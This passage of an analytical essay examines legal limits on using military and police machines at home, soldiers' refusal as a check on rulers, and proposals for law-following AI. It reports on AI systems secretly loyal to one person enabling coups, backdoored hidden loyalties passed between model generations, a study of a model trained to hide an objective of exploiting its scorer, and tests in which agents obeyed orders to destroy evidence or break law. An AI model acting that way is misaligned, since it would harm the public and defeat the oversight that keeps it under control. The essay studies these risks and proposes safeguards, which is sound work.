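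In 2012 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed the armed forces to use military weapons in response to an accident of catastrophic proportions. It added that dangers from a crowd of demonstrators do not count as such an accident. A German government could not easily imitate the American deployments of 2025, but Article 87a limits only the armed forces, and the Federal Police belong to the interior ministry.

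### Three cases

If the US Army stationed armed drones over a federal courthouse during a protest, guarding the building would probably be lawful under Breyer's order. If a drone followed a protester down the street or drove back a crowd, it would be doing work on his list, and the Posse Comitatus Act would apply even with no soldier present. The act punishes whoever "uses any part of the Army", which an officer does by sending a drone. A related statute is less well suited to machines, because it requires the Pentagon to prevent "direct participation by a member" of the armed forces in searches and arrests. A government lawyer could argue that nobody participates directly in what an autonomous drone does, though a court might well answer that the person who activated it did.

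The August 2026 opinion may not extend to a drone pursuing people away from the courthouse, because it relies partly on a commander's traditional power to protect a military installation, and a courthouse is not one. The government also told the Supreme Court in the Illinois case that Guard members were better suited than regular soldiers to protecting federal property in cities because they had local knowledge and ties to the community, an argument that would be hard to make for a drone.

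The ordinary limits on police force apply to an armed drone, whoever owns it. An operator could not lawfully fire to protect a window, and could not claim self-defence when someone throws a stone at the drone. The Pentagon could get around the Posse Comitatus Act more easily by lending the drones to a civilian agency, as Congress generally allows it to do with its equipment. The act would mostly not apply if civilian officers flew them.

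A military unit that used AI to analyse purchased data about citizens' movements for the police, and sent them a list of suspects, would probably break the limits on military law enforcement, especially since evidence collection is on Breyer's list. The closest precedent is *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), in which an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service ran software that searched for every computer in Washington State sharing known images of child abuse and passed what he found on a civilian to the local police. The Ninth Circuit held that this broke the limits. The government would answer that Congress lets the military share information it acquires in the normal course of its operations, but that covers something a unit comes across by accident, not a search that the police requested.

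The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, also applies, though it is unclear how far. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of location records held by a phone company. Government agencies have argued that they need no warrant for data that anyone can buy, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it had bought phone location data on this basis. Dorf, in *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, thinks that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, but that the AI company Anthropic still had good reason to ask for an explicit ban in its contract. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* is more pessimistic and finds wide loopholes in the existing laws.

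Even a clear rule has little effect if nobody finds out about the search. Dreyer learned of the navy's software because prosecutors used the results against him, and the court still allowed the evidence. If the police use a list from such a search only to decide whom to watch, the people on it may never know. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit over the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs feared the programme but could not show that it had caused them specific harm.

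The third case is an interior ministry that builds its own robot force. The Posse Comitatus Act and the German limits on the army do not apply, and the government does not need to invoke the Insurrection Act. The main limits are the legislature's control of funding and the law on police use of force. In most of Europe, that law includes Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary". In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights examined how the authorities had planned the operation as well as how the soldiers who fired had acted. The same approach would let a court examine how a ministry had trained and tested its robots.

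A government might even try to reclassify soldiers as civilian officers. In an April 2025 memo, the US Department of Homeland Security argued that it could designate some National Guard members as immigration officers without violating the Posse Comitatus Act. Joseph Nunn of the Brennan Center told Scripps News that no court has ever accepted this argument (*DHS memo shows Trump administration explored using National Guard in immigration enforcement*). There is no public evidence that Guard members have made arrests on this basis.

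### Police robots

In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers and taken cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation, they attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive. People made every decision, and a grand jury later declined to charge the officers. Using a robot kept officers out of danger, but that also makes such a killing harder to justify in other cases. Police usually defend a shooting by pointing to the threat to an officer, and when a robot goes in first there may be time to wait.

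San Francisco shows how local consent can work. A 2021 California law requires elected officials to approve in public any police use of military equipment, including unmanned vehicles. In November 2022 the city's supervisors voted 8–3 to let police kill with robots as a last resort when lives were at risk. The vote attracted protests and national attention. A week later the supervisors reversed it and sent the question back to a committee. Without the state law, residents might have learned about the policy only after the police had used it.

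State laws differ on whether police may arm drones. North Dakota forbids lethal weapons on police drones, but its 2015 law left room for less lethal ones, while Minnesota forbids police to arm drones with any weapon. Both laws cover only aircraft, so neither would have barred police from using the robot in Dallas. In *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, Sinclair (2018) called for rules covering police robots generally and distinguished robots that patrol independently from those that accompany officers.

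States also have little power over federal agencies. The Ninth Circuit permanently blocked a California law that required federal immigration agents to display identification, as the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports. A state would therefore probably struggle to make a federal agency disarm its robots.

### Where the comparison with martial law fails

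The law on martial law and troops at home developed in response to governments that put large numbers of soldiers in public view. California could prove its case in three days partly because witnesses and military records showed where the troops had gone and what they did. Software that ranks citizens by how likely they are to attend a protest leaves no such public trace. A small drone may be visible, but a person on the ground can't tell whether the army, a border agency or the city police is flying it. Breyer found that even soldiers were not always easy to identify by their uniforms.

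A government could leave every court open, pass the test in *Milligan*, and still suppress protest. The army in Hawaii replaced the courts because it wanted to convict people. A government that can track the organisers of a protest and send armed machines to meet them may not need to convict anyone, since most people will stay at home.

Courts also take time to act, and machines could finish an operation before the first hearing. Breyer's first order against the Los Angeles deployment came within a week, but a higher court suspended it a week later, and the troops in Washington have stayed for a year after a judge ruled against them. The Posse Comitatus Act punishes only a person who *wilfully* uses the military to enforce the law, so if a drone used for guarding starts to follow people because of how engineers configured its software, prosecutors may find that nobody intended it.

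Defenders of existing law can reply that the rules on martial law were never the only protection. The Fourth Amendment applies to a federal agency as much as to the army, and so does human rights law in the countries that accept it. Murder is a crime whatever the weapon, including a robot. Machines may make prosecution easier, because they can record video, their position and the commands they receive, while a soldier may forget or lie.

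This reply is convincing when someone is killed in public, because there is a body, usually a family who will demand an explanation, and investigators who know which records to ask for. It is less convincing when an agency secretly watches people or frightens them without firing, because there may be no one with a case to bring. The agency also holds the records and can try to keep them secret.

Federal officers can also claim immunity from state prosecution for acts within their lawful duties, and the president can pardon federal crimes. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made it very hard for victims to sue individual federal officers for violating the Constitution. A victim can often sue the government for negligence or assault, but taxpayers then pay the damages, and the officials who sent the machine may lose nothing.

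## Soldiers' refusal as a limit on rulers

Soldiers who are ordered to misuse armed force can stop it the same day by refusing, whereas courts usually rule on such misuse long after it has happened.

### The cooperation argument

The argument that machines would remove a limit on rulers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A ruler who wants to seize power, or to abuse it on a large scale, needs many armed people to cooperate.
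2. Some of these people will refuse if the orders are bad enough.
3. Rulers foresee such refusals and hold back because of them.
4. Machines can do the work without these people.
5. Rulers with enough machines therefore lose one of their reasons to hold back.

The novelist Daniel Suarez came close to this argument in a 2013 talk, when he warned that drones able to kill without a human decision would let a few people hold a great deal of power. People who debated the talk online added that drones, unlike soldiers, can't mutiny. Others replied that a drone force would still need a large staff, and that most of the orders soldiers would refuse are ones their commanders don't want to give.

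The fullest version of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers, and argue that advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace all three. That person could then stage a coup without human supporters, even in an established democracy. Strikes would also lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, and about robots that fully replace soldiers, which no army has as of late 2026.

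### How many people a ruler needs

Forethought acknowledges that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains to Filan how this works, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis most of them try to end up on the winning side. The plotters occupy a radio station and some important buildings, then announce that the army supports them. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to look true. Officers who oppose the coup can't safely find out how many of their colleagues agree with them, so a tenth of the army can defeat the other nine-tenths without much fighting.

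A coup therefore needs a small group to act and everyone else to do nothing. Davidson thinks the same would be true of an automated army. If 10 percent of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the plotters would win.

Staying in power is harder than seizing it, because a government that wants to patrol cities and watch its opponents for years needs a large staff and needs most of the public to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The first premise is therefore more convincing for long-term repression than for coups, but long-term repression is also where machines could replace the most people.

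### The duty to disobey

A manifestly unlawful order is one whose illegality is so plain that a soldier must disobey it and can be punished for obeying. For example, in October 1956 an Israeli commander moved the evening curfew earlier in several Arab villages and told the border police to shoot anyone outside after it began. Many villagers were still at work and had not heard about the change. In Kafr Qasim, the police killed nearly 50 people on their way home. Most officers in charge of the other villages received the same order but let people return home. A military court later compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying above it and convicted eight of the policemen, all of whom were free within a few years.

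Few orders are as plainly illegal as this one. Nohle explains in *Reforming Military Obedience* that American military courts presume an order is lawful and accept disobedience as a way to test that presumption only when the order is clearly unlawful. A soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can go to prison.

According to Nohle, American soldiers may refuse orders that violate rules protecting human dignity, but not orders that violate the ban on aggressive war or bypass Congress. A soldier sent to Iran in 2026 could therefore have refused to shoot a prisoner, but could not have refused to go on the grounds that Congress had never approved the war. In 1995 an army medic, Michael New, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia because he considered the mission illegal. A court-martial convicted him, and the appeal courts upheld the conviction.

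German law leaves soldiers more room to refuse orders. Grimal and Pollard note in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that a German order must be compatible with human dignity and of "use for service". German courts have also protected a refusal on grounds of conscience. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff stopped working on a military software project because he feared it would help the American war in Iraq. One court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in 2005. In an automated force, many of the people who could refuse would have jobs like his, far from any fighting.

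Nohle wants soldiers to have a legal right to refuse any order that they honestly and reasonably believe exceeds the government's war powers. She doubts that this would cause chaos because, in research on obedience, people tend to obey even when no law requires it. But the law on war powers is often unclear even to experts. President Obama's lawyers disagreed about Libya, and judges disagreed about the National Guard deployment in Los Angeles. Soldiers applying her standard could reasonably have reached either conclusion in both cases, so a government would find it hard to know whether its army would act. The existing duty to refuse certain orders avoids this problem, but it covers little besides atrocities.

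### Leipzig, Moscow, Tunisia and Beijing

Most of the refusals that changed a country's politics had little to do with this legal duty. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Thousands of police, soldiers and members of factory militias were waiting, but some militia members had refused to turn up. Local officials could not get a clear decision from Berlin and told their forces to hold back. Those forces never had to refuse an order to fire, because nobody was willing to give one. The party leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post nine days later. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, explain that his colleagues feared his hard line would bring them all down.

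In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, led the resistance from the parliament building. The plotters planned to storm it with the KGB's Alpha unit, but its officers saw the crowd outside and decided against an attack that would have killed many people. Several senior generals were also unwilling, and the coup collapsed after three days. Two years later, during a dispute with parliament, Yeltsin ordered an assault on the same building. Many officers again hesitated, but a handful of tank crews agreed to shell it, which was enough for the assault to succeed.

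In Tunisia in 2011, soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles and posed for photographs with people protesting against President Ben Ali. The army's support for the protesters persuaded him to leave for Saudi Arabia. There is little evidence that he ordered the army chief, Rachid Ammar, to shoot protesters, although Ammar is popularly said to have refused such an order. The army's refusal to back Ben Ali mattered even though the police had obeyed him and had been shooting protesters for weeks.

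In May 1989, Chinese leaders ordered troops into Beijing to end the student protests. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men in. His superiors removed him, and he later went to prison. The 38th went into the city under other officers, and on the night of 3 June it was among the units that shot their way towards Tiananmen Square. Soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people. Croissant and colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers mixing with the protesters, but no whole unit changed sides.

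Xu outranked the militia members who stayed at home in Leipzig, and he refused more openly, but he achieved less. The Chinese leadership had made up its mind and could bring in units from all over the country. In Leipzig the leaders were divided, and in Moscow in 1991 the plotters had few other units they could trust with the assault. A refusal works when the ruler can't find a substitute in time, and a stock of machines would give him one that is always ready.

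### What the numbers show

Political scientists use "defection" for any serious withdrawal of support by soldiers or police. This includes deserting and quietly failing to carry out orders (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016, *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*).

Croissant and colleagues looked for cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded a dictator's removal, the police failed to contain it, and everything came to depend on the military. They found 40. Their "loyalty shift" means that the military declined to use large-scale force, whether it stayed in barracks or openly backed the protesters. Counting the outcomes they list gives these totals:

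| Military's response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (one case unknown) |

Dictators often fell even when the army fired on the crowds. The difference between 13 out of 15 and 12 out of 19 is small enough to be chance. The difference in democracy five years later is much larger and unlikely to be chance. But the countries where armies refused may already have been more likely to become democracies, as in much of eastern Europe in 1989.

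Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built a larger dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 (Harvard Gazette, *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change*, 2019). In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they concluded that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective as violent ones, partly because they win over members of the security forces. E-International Relations' review of the book cites their estimate that defections increase a campaign's probability of success by 60 percent.

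That estimate now warrants some caution. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book had misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026, and in August they defended their evidence as "surprisingly strong" in a working paper that Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects*. The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones, but the 60 percent figure comes from the same book and predates the corrections. *Disaggregating Defection* (2025) calls the evidence that nonviolence causes defections "limited and mixed". It finds that nonviolent campaigns make large-scale loyalty shifts more likely, but only for certain kinds of disloyalty.

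Even perfect data would leave the problem of reverse causation. If soldiers try to end up on the winning side, as Singh argues, they will defect when they expect the protesters to win, so defections would be a result of the campaign's success as well as a cause.

Suppose that 50 campaigns face weak governments and succeed 80 percent of the time, while another 50 face strong governments and succeed 10 percent of the time, whether or not soldiers defect. Soldiers can see which governments are weak, so they defect in 40 of the first 50 campaigns but only 10 of the second 50. On average, 33 of the 50 campaigns with defections will succeed, compared with 12 of the 50 without. A researcher who could not measure the weakness of governments would conclude that defections nearly triple the chance of success, although in this example they have no effect. Checking whether the defections came first would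 not fully solve the problem, because soldiers may defect when they expect a campaign to succeed.

Defections surely have some effect, since a government that can't find anyone to clear the streets has to negotiate or leave. But the statistics probably overstate it.

### Whether rulers hold back

If a ruler decides not to give an order because he expects his soldiers to refuse, there may be no record of it. None of these datasets can include such cases, so they could miss much of what refusal achieves.

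Rulers were trying to reduce their dependence on soldiers' consent long before they could buy drones. They promote relatives and set up rival forces to watch the army, and these efforts are the best evidence that they worry about refusal. Peace Science Digest summarises research that links dividing security forces into specialised bodies to a lower risk of defection. In an average country, the likelihood of defection in a given year of an opposition campaign was 76 percent with minimal division and 14 percent with moderate division. *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) seems to find the opposite, that defection is more likely under rulers who have used a broad set of measures to protect themselves from their own forces. One possible explanation is that a favoured guard stays loyal while the neglected regular army does not.

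Autocrats have good reason to fear their own side. According to a dataset that Croissant and colleagues cite, nonviolent mass protests brought down only 7 percent of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, while coups by the military or other insiders brought down a third. Machines that obeyed only the ruler would protect him against insiders as well as crowds.

The objection from 2013, that commanders rarely want to order what soldiers would refuse, is reasonable for the present American military. Davidson himself says its members strongly oppose breaking the law. But a president can replace commanders much faster than a million soldiers, so the objection is weaker for a force in which only the commanders are human.

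### Soldiers who should have refused, and soldiers who should have obeyed

Human soldiers commit atrocities that nobody ordered. They have tortured prisoners, raped civilians and cut off ears as trophies, out of revenge, fear or boredom. A machine has none of these motives, so a law-abiding government might harm fewer civilians with a well-tested machine force than with frightened young soldiers.

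Even when some soldiers refuse a terrible order, enough others may obey to carry it out. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, told his men they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting had begun, but the refusals made almost no difference, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

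Soldiers have also refused to obey elected governments. In March 1914, nearly 60 British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would rather lose their posts than impose Irish self-government on Ulster. The government promised in writing not to use the army for that purpose, but soon disowned part of the promise. The Egyptian army removed the dictator Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013, both times during mass protests. In Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), Chenoweth questions whether ordinary Egyptians forced one part of the regime to turn against the other. *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* reports that over a third of mutinies were violent, though only 6 percent of mutinies were associated with civilian deaths.

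In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, and most German generals refused to defend the elected government, which fled the city. Workers across the country went on strike, senior civil servants ignored the rebels' instructions, and the coup collapsed within five days. Military machines built to uphold the constitution would have protected the government better than its generals did. But if the rebels had controlled machines that could also run the railways and ministries, the strike might have failed.

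Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is therefore a veto that they can use for good or ill. Its value against a tyrant still outweighs the harm it can do to an elected government. An elected government obstructed by its soldiers can often turn to voters and courts, and it may get another chance, while people living under a dictator usually have no such alternatives.

### Crews, technicians and factories

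A drone that chooses its own targets still needs people to fuel it, load it and send it to the right area. The US Air Force once estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, while an F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 per mission. An F-16 mission lasts only a few hours, so per hour in the air, the Predator needed about seven people and an F-16 on a four-hour mission up to 25. Critics of the cooperation argument cited the original figures as evidence that drones do not save labour. The hourly comparison is rough, because the two aircraft do different jobs, but it suggests that drones can reduce the number of people needed while still requiring many.

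The people who remain in an automated military can also refuse orders. They can work slowly, or leave a battery uncharged and blame the supplier. A ruler might threaten them with his machines, but another crew would have to launch the machines, and the threat could start a civil war within his forces.

However, these people are less likely to refuse than soldiers facing a crowd. In Moscow, the Alpha officers could see whom they would have to kill. A technician who charges batteries 300 kilometres away may not learn what the drones did until the next day, if at all. Factory workers are even further removed, and their refusal does not affect machines already in the depots. Engineers and their employers may have more power, because armed forces depend on them for software.

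### From 60 percent to 5 percent

Suppose a country has an army of 100,000 soldiers and its president orders them to suppress his opponents. The work takes 60,000 people, but only 30,000 are willing to do it, so he fails. He then buys machines that reduce the number needed to 5,000. He now has six times as many willing soldiers as he needs, although nobody has changed their mind. Before he bought the machines, refusals by just over 40 percent of the army could stop him, but now more than 95 percent would have to refuse.

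Refusal would have stopped mattering long before the president got down to 5 percent. He has enough willing soldiers as soon as the work takes 30,000 people, so machines that need no staff have to do only half of it. Reducing the number to 5,000 would require them to do almost 92 percent. If machines that replace 20 soldiers need one person to run them, the two figures rise to about 53 and 96 percent. If only 10,000 soldiers were willing, machines without staff would have to do 83 percent of the work before he could ignore the rest of the army. The point at which refusal stops mattering therefore depends on how many people would obey as well as on the technology.

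The president can also be more selective when he needs fewer soldiers. If he needs 60,000, he has to take the army more or less as it is, but if he needs 5,000, he can choose the most loyal, pay them well and house them away from everyone else. If he also cuts the army to 10,000 soldiers, he again needs half of them, but he has chosen all 10,000.

Five thousand people are still too many to keep a secret. If each of them had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the plan in advance, independently of the others, the chance of the plan staying secret would be less than one percent. To have an even chance of secrecy, he could tell no more than about 700 people. He could improve his odds by telling most of them only about their own tasks.

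The calculation also assumes that the 5,000 are interchangeable, which they may not be. If only 50 know how to load targets or update the software, those 50 can stop the entire force. Each would have more power than General Xu had in Beijing, at least until the president trained replacements, but 50 people are much easier to bribe or threaten than 60,000.

A legislature could deliberately keep the number of people able to refuse orders high by requiring a separate officer for every small group of armed machines. Forethought also suggests this, along with machines that themselves refuse illegal orders. The armed forces would then lose some of the personnel savings that made the machines attractive, and a government at war would be tempted to drop this rule before others.

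## Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A government that replaces soldiers with machines could try to build the soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders into the machines. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a detailed legal case for this in *Law-Following AI*. They define a law-following AI as an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) that is loyal to the person it works for but will not break the law for them. It refuses illegal orders and avoids illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones.

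In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that officials should verify that an AI agent obeys at least the core of constitutional and criminal law before giving it any government power. The paper is mainly about future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are less confident about requirements outside government, and have not settled which laws agents should follow or whether private companies should have to use law-following agents.

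### Loyalty, law and ethics

O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that simply serves its operator an "AI henchman". A henchman may obey the law most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped, but it breaks the law whenever its operator would gain and the risk is low. In one of their scenarios, a president who is losing an election in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. AI henchmen would lack the conscience and fear of prison that might lead human officers to refuse.

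Davidson told Filan that it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots to follow only the commander-in-chief's instructions. If so, Congress would have to pass a law to require anything more.

An AI that follows its own ethics would also refuse some lawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that AI follow the law because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about it, whereas an AI's ethics usually come from the company that trained it. They mention Google's Gemini image generator, which in 2024 depicted German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse, leading critics to suspect that the company's politics had shaped the product. A weapon trained to follow its developer's values could refuse to carry out an operation that a legislature had lawfully approved.

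A machine that refuses only unlawful orders will carry out orders that are cruel but legal. The militia members who stayed at home in Leipzig in 1989, for example, were defying a government that also made the laws. A machine that followed East German law might have cleared the streets. Law-following AI could therefore replace only part of what human refusal achieved, and it would work best in countries whose laws are good.

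The proposal also gives AI agents legal duties without legal rights, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) considers its central innovation. Some scholars at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge worried that this would draw attention away from the developers, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Weapons do not need this new legal status, because a legislature can forbid the armed forces to buy any weapon that fails a test of whether it refuses unlawful orders.

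### Safeguards against a loyal machine army

Forethought recommends that developers and governments write loyalty to the law into the rules for AI systems and into government contracts. One of its scenarios shows why the details matter. A military buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey.

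It also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. That amount could be very small. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten. Dividing a fleet equally among ten commanders would not be enough, since each would control 10 percent, a share that Davidson thinks could win if the rest did nothing.

Requiring several officials to approve the same order is safer than requiring only one. Suppose that any three of five officials must approve an attack inside the country, and that each independently has a 10 percent chance of going along with a coup. The chance that at least three would go along is below one percent. If each official also has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance of failing to find three is equally small. But if the president appoints all five for their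 loyalty, they are not independent and the calculation no longer holds, so the legislature or the courts should choose some of them.

Split control does not help if the machines have a hidden loyalty, meaning they appear to serve the armed forces but actually serve someone else. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely culprit. That person could have one generation of AI systems build the same loyalty into the next, until it reached the systems that design weapons. The military might test each weapon carefully and still miss a loyalty that began years earlier in a company's internal software.

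Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, although Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. In a 2025 experiment that it cites, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The objective was to exploit errors in the software that scored the model's answers, not to serve a particular person, and four teams are too few for a reliable detection rate. Still, the result supports Forethought's recommendation that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. If a company refuses such access, perhaps to protect trade secrets, its product is much harder to trust.

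Future audits may be harder because the company that built the system may have much better AI than its auditors. Forethought therefore wants several independent groups to do the testing and several companies to supply the military. Using several suppliers would also make it less likely that a single hidden loyalty or security flaw would affect the entire force.

A record of every command would help investigators find out who had tried to misuse the machines. In Los Angeles in 2025, commanders received a disputed oral instruction about the limits on troops. A machine, by contrast, acts on commands that reach it as data, so its record could be complete. The system should send a sealed copy of each command to a court or a legislative committee as it arrives, because the executive could otherwise delete the record. Records do not stop a coup in progress, but they would make officials think harder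 about joining one that might fail.

### Two commanders, one drone force

Suppose a president's term ends at noon on 20 January. He claims that the election he lost was fraudulent and that he is still in office, while his opponent takes the oath before a judge. By one o'clock, both have given orders to the same 1,000 armed drones near the capital. He orders them to keep legislators out of the parliament building, while she orders them to protect the legislators and force him out of his residence.

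Having drones obey whoever has valid credentials works well in an ordinary handover between presidents but badly in a disputed one. The old president has an advantage because his staff still hold valid credentials. A law could make his credentials expire when his term ends at noon, but somebody would have to issue new ones. The choice of president might then depend on the officer or contractor who runs the login system, and both sides would try to reach that person first.

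Drones that apply their own reading of the law should help the rightful president, but only if their software has accurate information on whether officials have certified the result, whether a court has overturned it, and whether the documents it receives are genuine. Forethought warns that AI systems may have less context than people and be easier to fool, and that a leader with the best AI advisers could search for legal arguments that work on the military's software. The side that controls the drones' information therefore has an advantage, as does the company that trained them. A thousand copies of the same software could also all reach the same wrong conclusion within seconds, whereas human officers would probably disagree with one another.

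When two people claim the presidency, a drone's software could refuse some orders without determining which claim is valid. Neither claimant may lawfully order an attack on legislators walking to work, so the software could refuse that order from both. It would need to determine who is president only for orders that a lawful commander could give, such as guarding a building.

If the drones freeze, whoever already occupies the important buildings or has other armed people gains the advantage. The old president could keep his residence with a few hundred loyal police. A plotter with the secret loyalty of a tenth of the force would also benefit if the other nine-tenths froze. If any rival claim triggered a freeze, a rebellious general could disable the government's drones by declaring himself commander-in-chief. The law should therefore define which claims count, for example only those of the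 sitting president and of a candidate whom election officials have declared the winner. It should also let air defences keep working, so that a foreign enemy does not benefit.

If the drones wait for a court or the legislature to decide, whoever holds the buildings gains in the meantime, and the side with allies in that institution gains in the end. Courts can be fairly quick when they have to be. The US Supreme Court effectively settled the 2000 presidential election 35 days after the vote, more than a month before the inauguration. But a dispute that begins on inauguration day doesn't leave that much time, and armed men can keep judges from meeting.

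The best default is probably to disable both claimants' credentials for any use of force at home and have the drones accept new ones only after two of three institutions, such as the highest court and each house of the legislature, have confirmed the same person. The drones would refuse plainly illegal attacks throughout. This arrangement still favours a usurper who has loyal human forces, so it works only if the police and the rest of the army are outside his control. The legislature would also have to adopt it years in advance, while nobody knows whom it will help.

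### How reliably current models refuse

AI models can answer many legal questions correctly. O'Keefe and colleagues note in a workshop report that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. On *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military rules, 20 models' average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 percent. Even the best model got about one answer in 20 wrong, which is a lot for a system that decides whether an order is lawful.

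An AI agent can know the law and still break it. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested agents on collecting data from websites that prohibited it. When the instructions did not mention the law, the agents complied with the prohibitions less than 5 percent of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested agents on realistic commercial tasks in which they could choose copyrighted material. Telling them to respect copyright greatly reduced violations. When told to disregard the law, models with publicly available weights chose far more copyrighted works, but proprietary models were less affected.

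The copyright result is worrying because the models' compliance depended so much on what the user wanted, which is how a henchman behaves. With no mention of copyright, people chose copyrighted works about as often as the proprietary models did, but when told to comply, they did better than every model in the test.

Illegal data collection is much less serious than an unlawful attack, and models may refuse serious crimes more reliably. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested this with a fictional chief executive who told an AI agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violent crime. The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each model, and most of the models usually obeyed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, Grok-4 refused half the time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 never refused.

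The differences between models suggest that developers can train an AI to refuse serious crimes. But ten refusals in ten runs are weak evidence of reliability. A model that obeyed a quarter of the time would still refuse all ten times in about 6 percent of such tests. Every run also used the same scenario, and a model might respond differently to a more plausible story.

Even a high refusal rate might not be enough for a weapon. If each of 1,000 drones independently refused an illegal order 95 percent of the time, about 50 would still carry it out, nearly as many as the troops who took power in Dahomey. If the drones shared the same software and information, their decisions would not be independent, and all 1,000 might obey. None of these experiments tested weapons. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures whether agents break European Union law during harmless-looking tasks, but it does not yet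 cover multi-step tasks. A military test would need many versions of the same unlawful order, including some with forged documents and a persuasive legal opinion.

### Objections to machines that refuse

The people most likely to misuse a machine force may also have the power to decide what the law means. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If the drones that attacked boats in 2025 had been designed to treat that office's opinions as law, they would have operated as if the 60-day limit on hostilities did not apply. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a machine that rejected such an opinion would intrude on the president's authority.

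They also consider having the AI predict how a court would rule, but many limits on the executive are unlikely ever to be tested in court. And if machines followed every new ruling, a single judge could change how an entire force behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes first. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law, as Hitler did in March 1933 when the German parliament gave his government the power to legislate.

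The most practical reply is to limit refusal to a short list of orders that are illegal under any serious reading of the law, such as attacking legislators, judges or peaceful protesters. Such a list would not have stopped the boat strikes, but it would cover the orders that matter most in a coup. Changing the list would require a public vote, which would at least warn people.

Another objection is that only people may make legal judgments about the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, holds that these laws bind the people who plan and carry out attacks, and that they cannot hand their obligations to a machine. This is a strong argument against letting software approve an attack, but a weaker one against letting it block an attack, since an officer must still judge the attack lawful before it can go ahead. However, officers may treat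 the absence of a refusal as legal approval and stop checking for themselves.

Armed forces may also not want to buy weapons that disobey. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) shows how strong this resistance could be. Researchers tested 31 public and three military models on legitimate military questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Some models refused nearly all of the questions, up to 98.2 percent. The researchers want military models that never refuse.

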